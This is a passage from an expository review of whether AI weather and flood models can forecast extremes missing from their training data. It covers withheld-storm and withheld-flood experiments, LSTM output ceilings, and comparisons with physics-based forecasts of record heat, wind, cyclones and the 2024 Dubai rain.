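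These positions overlap, since reliabilists also count expert knowledge as evidence and Knüsel and colleagues also count past accuracy. Critics have mostly attacked reliabilism. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that a system's internal features are indispensable to its reliability, and raises the problem of errors that are themselves opaque. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor and a system that disagree about a patient. Trusting whichever is more reliable doesn't settle the disagreement, because one may be more reliable across all patients and the other for patients like this one.

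Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliability also depends on the people who use a system and on the ethical stakes. People who act on a result need reasons they can assess for themselves, which usually requires institutions to divide the work. A passenger can't check whether 8 m/s² is a reasonable braking limit for the car ahead, or whether it still holds on ice, but an engineer can measure braking on ice and a regulator can require the passenger's car to use the result.

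## Experiments that withhold extreme storms and floods from training

Researchers can delete every example of one kind of event from the training data, train one model on the remaining data and another on the complete data, and test both on that kind of event. If only the model trained on the complete data predicts the events well, the missing examples caused the other model's failure. If both fail, the events may simply be hard to predict.

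Real surprises rarely allow such a clear conclusion. If a model fails to forecast a record heatwave, any other model might have failed too, and if it succeeds, its training data may have contained a similar event on another continent. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) therefore recommends removing extremes and retraining to measure how much forecasts depend on similar events in the training data.

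These experiments are stress tests and do not imitate normal use, since no forecasting service would delete its most valuable training examples. A deployed model has learned from every storm on record, so the scenarios it is missing are storms stronger than any of those. The experiments show how the same kind of model behaves when the strongest storms in its training data are weaker.

### Removing the strongest hurricanes

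Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran such an experiment on tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. They used FourCastNet, a network that takes 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid and predicts their values six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in as input extends the forecast to several days. The training data covered 1979–2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

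The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues set one threshold at 988 hectopascals (hPa), below which a storm is roughly Category 3 or higher on the five-step hurricane scale, and another at 970 hPa, below which it is roughly Category 5. They prepared five training sets.

| Training set | Samples removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| noTC | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the data |
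| Rand | A random quarter of the data, but none with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa |
| noWP | All with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| noNA | All with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The Rand set controls for the amount of training data. It has as many samples as noTC and the same mix of seasons, so if a model does well when trained on Rand but badly when trained on noTC, the smaller amount of data is not the reason.

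Sun and colleagues trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set, starting from different random parameters, for 25 models in all. They had to train every copy from scratch because an existing FourCastNet had already learned from the storms they wanted to withhold. Each copy took about a week on four graphics processors, so the whole experiment used about 700 processor-days. The computing required is one reason such experiments are uncommon.

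The test cases were the 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. More than 20 storms reached Category 5 in those years, but many of them are weaker in ERA5 than they were in reality. For each storm, Sun and colleagues ran every copy from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per training set.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day. The models trained on Full and Rand forecast this strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. All 255 forecasts from the noTC models had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure above 980 hPa for the full five days. People relying on them would have prepared for a moderate storm. All five noTC models made the same mistake, so comparing their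 forecasts would not have revealed it.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the noTC models captured some of the first day's strengthening, but then the pressure nearly stopped falling and barely went below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the starting state already contained a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, and the models predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in that data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the computation had become unstable and was about to break down.

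Standard tests did not reveal the problem, so a weather service relying on them would have had no reason to prefer one model to another. The noTC models matched the others on global weather, on tropical weather in general, and on storms of Categories 1 and 2. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the models trained on Full, probably because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

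This is strong evidence about FourCastNet and tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they tested only FourCastNet, which they chose partly because it took relatively little compute to train. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), there are good reasons to expect AI models to pass tests on real record-breaking weather. Sun and colleagues also note that models may be able to learn some other kinds of extreme weather from weaker examples.

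### Strong storms in another ocean

The noTC data included very low pressures from mid-latitude storms, but these did not help because such storms work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its winds are strongest near the centre. A mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. In the tropics, wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, whereas mid-latitude storms often combine low pressure with weak winds. The noTC data therefore lacked the combination of low pressure and other variables found in tropical cyclones.

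Training on strong storms from one ocean did help the models forecast strong storms in another. The models trained on noWP, which has no strong Western Pacific typhoons, still forecast that every Category 5 typhoon in the test would strengthen, often to a pressure well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 typhoons, they did about as well as the models trained on Full. The noNA models had similar success with Atlantic hurricanes. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a network could have learned to forecast strong storms only where they occurred in the training data.

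Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) name the two abilities in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, a study of Dubai's record rainfall in 2024. They use *extrapolation* only for learning from weaker events in the same place. *Translocation* is learning about an event that is new to one place from similar events, at least as strong, in other places. FourCastNet failed at extrapolation and partly succeeded at translocation.

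One limit on this success is that the noNA models still had most of the world's strong cyclones to learn from. North Atlantic storms made up only about 9% of the cyclones that Sun and colleagues removed to make noTC, while Western Pacific storms made up about half. Models trained on either one-ocean set also forecast worse than those trained on Full, perhaps simply because those sets contain fewer strong storms.

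Translocation also makes it harder to tell when a scenario is missing. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, points out that an event without precedent in one location may have precedents elsewhere in a global training set. To check whether a scenario is missing, a developer has to search the whole dataset for events that work the same way. A search for equally low pressures would have found many mid-latitude storms and wrongly suggested that the noTC data covered Category 5 tropical cyclones.

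*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withholds extreme rainstorms from a different kind of model, StormGen, which generates artificial storms to supplement short rainfall records. Its developers excluded from training all 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. For each excluded window, StormGen then generated 32 storms from the initial rainfall and a setting for extreme storms, which the developers had defined from the training data. A forecasting model has no such setting and must predict from the present state of the atmosphere whether a storm will become extreme. Even if StormGen's storms were realistic, the experiment would not show whether a forecasting model can warn of a particular extreme storm.

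### A physical balance that all the models broke

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed physics. In a tropical cyclone, the pressure difference pushes air inwards, while the centrifugal and Coriolis forces push it outwards. (The Coriolis force comes from the Earth's rotation.) Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, these forces nearly cancel, a condition called gradient-wind balance:

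*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*.

Here *Z* is the height at which the air has a given pressure, *r* is the distance from the centre, *V* is the wind speed around it, *g* is the acceleration of gravity, and *f* depends on latitude. At 20 degrees latitude and 50 km from the centre, a wind of 50 m/s makes the right-hand side 0.05 + 0.0025 m/s², so the surface of equal pressure must rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre outwards. With a wind of 25 m/s, the rise is only about 1.4 metres per kilometre.

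The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance at all distances from the centre. Forecasts from both the noTC models and the models trained on Full violated it within about 200 km of the centre. In both, the wind that would balance the pressure field peaked too far out. In forecasts from the earlier starting time, the Full models came slightly closer to the balance, but the difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

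Physical consistency did not indicate skill here. One group of models forecast Category 5 storms fairly well and the other missed them completely, yet both violated the same physical balance to about the same degree. A program that rejected every unbalanced forecast would have discarded the useful warnings along with the forecasts that missed the storms. Better balance would not have guaranteed accuracy either, because a forecast of 25 m/s with a slope of 1.4 metres per kilometre satisfies the equation perfectly even if the real storm has winds of 50 m/s.

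The experiment leaves open whether training a model to obey the balance would improve its forecasts of unseen storms. A SIAM News article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues calls physics-informed AI "a mathematical necessity" in a heading and asks whether more constraints could improve extrapolation. The research paper concludes more cautiously that the models failed mainly because the training data lacked strong storms, and that enforcing the balance would be difficult and might not help. The paper's evidence supports this caution, since the models trained on Full did well without the balance.

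Sun and colleagues see more promise in using physics to produce the missing examples. A physics-based model can simulate very strong storms, but placing them in a realistic global weather map without causing other errors is an unsolved problem. Another option is rare-event sampling, in which researchers run many simulations, use a fast AI model to guess which will produce extremes, and devote their computing time to those. The resulting storms can go into the training set.

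### Floods, and a network that conserves water

Flood researchers have run similar experiments, and networks did better. The task is to predict a river's daily discharge from the weather over its basin, the area of land that drains into it. Hydrologists divide the discharge by the basin's area and state it in millimetres per day so they can compare it with rainfall. A "5-year flood" is one with a 20% chance of being exceeded in any year.

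The usual network for this task is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). It reads the past year's weather one day at a time, each time updating a set of numbers called memory cells. These can come to represent quantities such as snow on the ground or water in the soil, although nobody assigns them that meaning.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested the common view that deep learning networks become unreliable in extreme events. Using data from 498 American basins, they trained a network only on years whose largest flood was no bigger than a 5-year flood. They compared it with the Sacramento model, a simple set of equations that they fitted to the same years, and the US National Water Model, a more detailed physics-based system. In the original results, the network predicted peak flows better than both models in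 almost all comparisons, including most of those for withheld floods.

In January 2023, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues reported in *Corrigendum to "Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events"* that their program had divided the data wrongly because it started each year on 10 January instead of 1 October. With the error fixed, the National Water Model did best for floods rarer than the 25-year level. That comparison is uneven, because the model's developers had calibrated it on the years 2009–2013, which lie inside the test period, without leaving out extremes. The comparison with the Sacramento model is fairer, and the network still beat that model on every measure.

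Frame and colleagues also tested a mass-conserving LSTM, which has a hard physical constraint that no water is created or lost at any step. Each memory cell holds water, measured in millimetres. The network divides the day's rain among the cells, moves water between them, and releases a share of each cell's content. If the cells hold 80 mm, 40 mm of rain falls and the network releases a quarter of the total, then 30 mm leaves and 90 mm remains. One cell collects water that never reaches the river, such as water that evaporates, so the prediction excludes its outflow.

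This constraint lowered skill on the withheld floods. The corrigendum reports that the fix changed the results of both networks and the Sacramento model by similar amounts, so the finding probably stands. Frame and colleagues were surprised, because an ordinary LSTM can fail to account for all the water from an unusually heavy rainfall, while a mass-conserving one must account for it. But a mass-conserving LSTM can still distribute that water in many ways. In the example, any discharge from 0 to 120 mm on that day conserves mass, so the law alone does little to constrain the size of a flood.

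They argue that a constraint can only reduce the set of functions a network can represent, so it adds value only if it helps training find a better one. This seems incomplete when the training data omit a scenario, because a good constraint could also help by narrowing down the functions that fit the training floods equally well, even if it made training no easier. Their result does show that conservation of mass was not a good enough constraint to do this.

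### Networks and hybrids beyond the 5-year flood

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a hybrid model in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, using 531 American basins with 34 years of records each. They trained the model on years that stayed below the basin's 5-year flood and tested it on years that exceeded it. They left a gap of 365 days between training and test periods so that the network, which takes a year of weather as input, could not learn from test data.

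The physical part was HBV, a simple model that treats a basin as a few connected buckets. Rain and melting snow fill the buckets, and each drains in proportion to its content. In the hybrid, an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, updating some of them daily, and these copies compute the discharge. The other models compared were a plain LSTM and HBV alone, fitted separately to each basin.

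Hydrologists score such models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)².

A perfect model has an efficiency of 1, and a model that always predicts the river's average discharge has an efficiency of 0. Suppose the observed discharge on three days is 2, 4 and 18 mm, with a mean of 8, and a model predicts 3, 5 and 14. The squared errors add up to 18 and the squared deviations from the mean to 152, so the efficiency is 1 − 18/152, or about 0.88. The efficiency is high even though the model underestimated the flood on the third day by 22%.

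Over the whole test period, the median efficiency was 0.75 for the network, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. But most days in a flood year are ordinary, so Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also compared the percentage errors of 17,580 individual peaks, grouped by how rare they were.

| Size of the peak | Result |
|---|---|
| 1- to 5-year (within the training range) | Network slightly better than the hybrid and HBV |
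| 5- to 25-year | Network slightly better than the hybrid and HBV |
| 25- to 50-year and 50- to 100-year | Network and hybrid about equal |
| Over 100-year | All three about equal |

In the three rarest groups, the network and the hybrid differed less from each other than repeated trainings of the same model did. Errors generally increased with rarity and were close to 60% for the largest floods. None of the models would have been a good basis for deciding how high to build a dam, and because their errors were similarly large, the comparison is poor evidence for or against adding physics.

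The models missed the largest floods for different reasons. The network's output had an upper limit of 83.9 mm per day. In a group of Pacific Northwest basins, seven of the ten with the largest errors had floods above that limit. HBV and the hybrid had no such limit and predicted higher peaks, but their buckets have no fast path for surface runoff, so they predict peaks that are too low in short, violent floods. This was a particular disadvantage in dry basins, where the network did better.

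Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events*, got a more favourable result with a hybrid of the same family. The hybrid outperformed an LSTM on floods at or above the 5-year level, and its advantage grew as floods became rarer. For floods at or above the 50-year level, its median efficiency was 0.06 higher, and it had the smaller peak error in 80% of events. They suggest that the hybrid underestimated peaks less because it conserves mass and because of the way its equations exchange water between stores.

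Both teams used the same collection of American basins and very similar equations, so the disagreement probably comes from details of the models and their training. Song and colleagues found that the choice of training score affected their hybrid more than the LSTM. A developer can't assume that a hybrid will extrapolate well just because its equations are sound. An advantage of 0.06 is useful, but it doesn't make a poor prediction of a very rare flood reliable.

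Guan, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Observed Extremes*, tested another kind of hybrid in 416 Central European basins, withholding floods above the 10-year level, about three per basin, from training. They ran one of three hydrological models and gave its internal quantities, such as soil moisture and snow, to an LSTM as extra inputs. These hybrids were the most accurate on familiar floods, but their advantage shrank on the withheld ones, where GR4J, a hydrological model with only four main parameters, was competitive with the networks. All the models tended to underestimate the withheld peaks, by more than 50%. Because a network still computes the final number, the physical inputs do not remove the limits on its output.

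### Why the network's output levels off

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) studied this limit in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. They trained an LSTM and a hybrid on 196 Swiss basins without withholding any floods. For 201 days of heavy rain in 25 of the basins, they then replaced the recorded rainfall with the amounts that Swiss meteorologists expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years and that engineers use to design flood defences.

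In three basins with especially strong responses, the one-day rainfall increased by 39% from the 50-year to the 300-year event. The hybrid's predicted peak rose by 51%, but the network's rose by only 6%. Real basins usually behave more like the hybrid, because a growing share of the rain runs off as the ground saturates. The network predicted at most 60 mm per day, even when Baste and colleagues entered 1,000 mm of rain per day for several days.

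The reason lies in the LSTM's formulas. Its prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the outputs of its memory cells:

prediction = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … , with *h* = *o* × tanh(*c*).

Here *c* is the content of a cell and *o* is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it the cell passes on. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, each *h* does too, so the prediction can never exceed *b* plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. With *b* = 5 and weights of 20, −10 and 15, the upper limit is 50, however much rain falls. In the Swiss network, the upper limit was 73 mm per day on average.

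The network did not even get that far, because of how its memory cells fill up. Each day, the content of a cell changes according to

*c*(today) = *f* × *c*(yesterday) + *i* × *g*,

where *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1 and *g* between −1 and 1. One day of rain can thus add less than 1 to a cell, whether it brings 100 mm or 1,000. A cell that starts at zero can reach at most tanh(1), or 0.76, after one day, but up to 0.995 after three. Consistent with this, Baste and colleagues found that heavier one-day rain hardly increased the number of cells close to their limits, while three-day rain increased it substantially. In most one-day events, the factor *i* kept the new rain out of memory or *f* discarded the earlier wetness.

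Unlike a ReLU network's output, an LSTM's flattens outside the data, so it will tend to underestimate any flood that is large enough.

The training data also included floods far above the ceiling. The largest reached 183 mm per day, and 66 days exceeded 73 mm. The network processed each of them 20 times during training and still could not reproduce them. Those days made up about 0.01% of the data, so fitting ordinary days well improved the average training score more than fitting the floods did. Underrepresenting these floods in training had much the same practical effect as omitting them.

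Baste and colleagues raised the ceiling with a larger network and more varied data.

| Network | Ceiling (mm per day) | Highest prediction reached | Largest flood in its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss and American data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Counting large floods more heavily in the training score can also improve the predicted peaks, but it makes predictions somewhat less accurate on other days. Baste and colleagues think the problem lies in how people train these networks, not in LSTMs as such. They may be right, since the formulas allow larger network weights. Anyone who plans to use an LSTM for flood design can compute the ceiling on its predictions from those weights in advance and reject the model if the ceiling is too low.

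Because the rain was artificial, there are no measured floods to compare with the predictions, so the experiment shows only that the hybrid responded more plausibly, not that it was right. On real weather from the test years, the network had a higher median efficiency than the hybrid (0.84 against 0.79), and its error was slightly smaller on the same 201 days with their recorded rain. A developer choosing by these scores would have picked the network despite its ceiling.

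### Why storms and floods gave different results

The flood experiments look much more encouraging than the storm experiment, partly because many of their test cases were closer to the training data. Sun and colleagues removed Category 3 to 5 storms from training and tested on Category 5, which left a gap of two categories. Many of the withheld floods were only a little larger than a 5-year flood. On floods further beyond the training data, the flood models also did badly, with errors near 60%.

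Training on many basins together probably helped too. The flood experiments used a different threshold for each basin, and a 5-year flood in a wet coastal basin can be larger, in millimetres, than a 100-year flood in a dry one. A network trained on all 531 basins may therefore have learned about large floods from other rivers, which is translocation, although the experiment looks like a test of extrapolation. If so, the closer comparison in the storm experiment is the removal of strong storms from a single ocean, which also gave partial success. Applying one threshold in millimetres to every basin would help to separate translocation from extrapolation.

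The tasks also differ in their inputs. A flood model is given the extreme rainfall and only has to convert it into discharge. FourCastNet had to predict how the storm would strengthen, in six-hour steps from its own earlier outputs, so a small bias towards values seen in training could build up over five days.

Errors in rainfall data affect the comparison between ordinary networks and models constrained by physics. In two of the largest American floods, both in Oregon, the rivers carried more water than the recorded rainfall. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect faulty rainfall measurements, though melting snow could also explain the excess. A model that conserves mass can't produce water that its inputs lack, so it carries a shortfall in the rainfall data into its predictions, whereas an ordinary LSTM can learn to correct measurements that are regularly too low. This may be one reason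 the mass-conserving network did worse.

An experiment in Belgium avoids this problem by using only simulated weather. *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?* (Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) describes training one network on rainfall from a detailed climate simulation of Western Europe and a second on the same data with the heaviest rainfall masked. The simulation supplies both the training data and the correct answers, so measurement errors cannot favour either network. The results will apply to the real climate only as far as the simulation is accurate.

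How well a network compares with a physical model also depends on the quality of the physical model. HBV assumes that buckets drain in proportion to their content and that snow melts in proportion to how far the temperature is above a threshold. When a network beats HBV, this simplicity is part of the reason. Physics-based weather models solve detailed equations of atmospheric motion, so a network's success against HBV is little guide to how it would compare with them. Sun and colleagues compared their networks only with each other and with ERA5, so their experiment does not show how a physics-based weather model would have done on the same 20 storms.

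## Forecasts of real record-breaking weather compared

Researchers compare learned and physics-based weather models on unprecedented events by scoring both on real days when the weather broke local records from the learned models' training years. If the learned models miss an event that the physics-based models forecast well, the event can't simply have been unpredictable.

A *deterministic forecast* gives a single value for each place and time, such as 38 °C in London at noon on Tuesday. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts, often about fifty, that differ slightly in their starting states or random inputs. The share of them above 38 °C serves as the probability of exceeding that temperature. A *proper score* rates probability forecasts so that forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

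### Single forecasts of record weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 reconstruction for 1979–2017, the years most of the learned models were trained on. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of them.

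The learned models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from Fudan University. The physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution deterministic model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all the weather of 2020, HRES had larger wind errors than all three learned models at nearly all lead times (how far ahead the forecasts were made), and larger temperature errors than GraphCast and Fuxi at most of them. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost all lead times, and its advantage was greatest in the first few days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for 2018.

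In two-day forecasts, the learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. They forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, as if their output had a soft limit near the old extreme. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The learned models also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones.

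The version of GraphCast in the 2020 test had also trained on data from 2018 and 2019, so some of the "records" may not have been records relative to its training data. It still did worse than HRES, which makes the result stronger.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned models interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical principles allow HRES to extrapolate. In *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from Zhang's institute, KIT, a co-author goes further, saying that the laws of physics keep forecasts like those from HRES reliable in atmospheric states nobody has observed. The study shows only that HRES made smaller errors than three learned models, not that its forecasts are reliable in such states.

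### Why an average misses records

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that HRES is the wrong comparison. The learned models were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict an average of the possible outcomes, like the braking model whose data mixed wet and dry stops. HRES instead produces a single simulation of the atmosphere. An average will usually fall short of a record, even if the outcomes being averaged correctly include one.

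An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the temperature at some place varies around normal with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and a simulation has the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperature. A second forecaster multiplies the simulation's departure from normal by 0.9, which minimises the squared error. Both forecasts contain the same information. If everything follows a normal distribution, the errors in °C are as follows.

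| Days scored | Simulation: average error | Simulation: root mean square error | Shrunken forecast: average error | Shrunken forecast: root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 (slightly lower) |
| 10 °C above normal | −1.0 | 2.4 | −1.9 | 2.7 |
| 15 °C above normal | −1.5 | 2.6 | −2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 °C above normal | −2.0 | 3.0 | −3.8 | 4.3 |

The shrunken forecast is slightly more accurate over all days but less accurate on the hottest ones, and its bias grows in proportion to the heat. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, but here it arises without any difficulty in extrapolating. The growing bias is therefore weak evidence that learned models can't go beyond their training data.

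Statisticians call a related problem the forecaster's dilemma. If we score forecasts only on days when a record occurred, a forecaster who predicts a record every day will look excellent. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models using only cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors, although there were far fewer cases.

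This result is harder to explain by averaging. In the invented example, the shrunken forecast would win such a test, because on days when both forecasts are high, it is right on average and the simulation is too hot. Zhang and colleagues also raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts in steps and counted hits and false alarms at each step. Raising a muted forecast removes much of its disadvantage, so the two forecasts in the example would score nearly alike, but HRES still did better than the learned models. Both checks suggest that HRES's forecasts contained more information about records, at least in those years.

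These results are not decisive, because HRES had the advantage of being compared against ECMWF's own analysis. An analysis is an estimate of the current weather that combines measurements with a short physics-based forecast, and HRES starts from this one. Wessel and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies that applied the best possible statistical correction to deterministic forecasts. After correction, the learned forecasts contained more information about extremes than the physics-based ones.

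### Ensembles on the heat records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem of averages by comparing ensembles. They tested two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also tested a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a standard statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

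Their main measure for records was the Brier score, a proper score equal to

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability of a record and *o* is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 10% can expect 0.25. The Brier skill in the table is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the score of the physics-based ensemble. The last column gives the number of records that occurred for every 100 that the forecast probabilities implied.

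| Ensemble | Brier skill for records, 72 hours ahead | Records hotter than every member | Records per 100 forecast, 72 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 0 (reference) | 39–45% | 148 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 97 |

The ranges in the middle column cover lead times from 12 to 120 hours. One example of a miss is the forecast for London on 19 July 2022. Even twelve hours before the peak, every member of the physics-based ensemble was too low, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one London reached.

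ECMWF's ensemble is based on the laws of physics, but its probabilities were still unreliable on record days. Its members were too similar, with a spread of only about two-thirds of the typical error at short lead times. The statistical correction widened the spread and removed most of the misses, but it also made the ensemble forecast too many records. Much of the difference in misses therefore came from how ECMWF represented uncertainty, not from the equations. The learned ensembles still had better Brier scores than the corrected ECMWF ensemble.

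Zhang and colleagues had expected ensembles of learned models to have similar trouble with records, because they train on the same historical data. But for record heat in 2022, the learned ensembles did no worse than the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the learned models may still be limited in their ability to extrapolate.

### Which records, and according to whom

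The size of the learned models' advantage depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Many of the unmatched records fell on nearby days or in neighbouring cells. Some of the disagreement comes from mountains, which ERA5's coarser grid smooths out.

The figures in the table above use ECMWF's analysis, on which the learned ensembles were partly trained. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours (midnight in London), and the learned ensembles did at 84 hours (noon). An older learned ensemble trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020, clearly winning when scored against ERA5 but doing badly against ECMWF's analysis.

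Thermometer readings are a more independent test, although both reconstructions also use them. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The learned ensembles still missed about half of the station records, which were hotter than any member predicted, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. The advantage for heat therefore looks real, but 24% probably overstates the improvement people on the ground would notice.

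The two teams tested different models in different years, so both results can be right. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind, and the evidence from records still favours HRES for these. They also used a single year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model in parallel. That seems sensible as long as forecasters can't tell in advance which kind will miss the next record.

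### Tropical cyclones: better tracks, weak winds

The best recent evidence on learned ensembles' wind forecasts comes from Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. They tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on tropical cyclones from 2025 that reached hurricane strength. For each lead time, they turned the ensemble's predicted storm positions into a probability map and read off the probability at the storm's true position. FGN gave the true positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms.

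Chalumeau and colleagues started with 53 storms but dropped those for which too few ensemble members contained a recognisable cyclone. They also chose only storms that had formed, so the result does not cover false alarms. Hurricane-strength storms are common in the training data, so the test covers extreme storms but not unprecedented ones.

The wind forecasts were less accurate. FGN and an operational version of GenCast (Wessel and colleagues' WeatherGen) both underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. A warning based on a forecast like FGN's could cover the right coast but understate the damage. This fits the withheld-storm experiment, in which networks trained without strong storms still predicted the paths of Category 5 storms well.

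The weak winds may come partly from the training data. ERA5 underestimates peak winds in cyclones, and both learned models were trained first on it and then on ECMWF's analyses. Even after the second stage, their wind speeds remained closer to those in ERA5.

The forecasts reproduced the link between low central pressure and strong winds. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. Checking this relationship would therefore not have revealed that the forecast storms were systematically too weak.

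### The Dubai rain of 2024

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. According to ERA5, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide around the city, compared with a maximum of 33 mm between 1979 and 2021. Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast had forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. Fuxi forecast about 25 mm five days ahead.

A day ahead, however, Fuxi predicted 44 mm, so it could exceed the local maximum of 33 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute most of its earlier shortfall to a loss of fine detail in longer forecasts. When the location of a narrow band of heavy rain is uncertain, training on squared error also rewards a model for averaging over the possible locations, which spreads a smaller amount of rain over a wider area.

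GraphCast probably succeeded through translocation, meaning that it learned from similar storms in other places. The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, a common type outside the tropics, and the training data included many elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that brought as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues also traced which inputs affected GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai and found that even a six-hour forecast drew on conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They did not retrain GraphCast without the similar storms, which would have taken a great deal of computing, so translocation remains an inference.

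GraphCast and ECMWF's physics-based model both forecast the Dubai storm fairly accurately, so the case doesn't favour either kind of model. It does show that a learned model can forecast nearly twice the local rainfall record. GraphCast did much worse on the heaviest rain worldwide. For five extratropical storms from 2020–2023 that brought about 90–100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30–60 mm, although its training data included wetter storms of the same kind.

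### New to a place, or new to the model

As Dubai's rain shows, weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather elsewhere in a model's training data, which limits every comparison based on local records. Zhang and colleagues defined records separately for each grid cell and month, so 25 °C on a February afternoon may count as a record in a town where every July is hotter. Many of the 162,751 heat records were therefore probably no hotter than temperatures in the training data from other places or seasons.

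A stricter test would use only events more extreme than any of the same kind in the training set. Few such events occur in any one year, so the results would have little statistical certainty.

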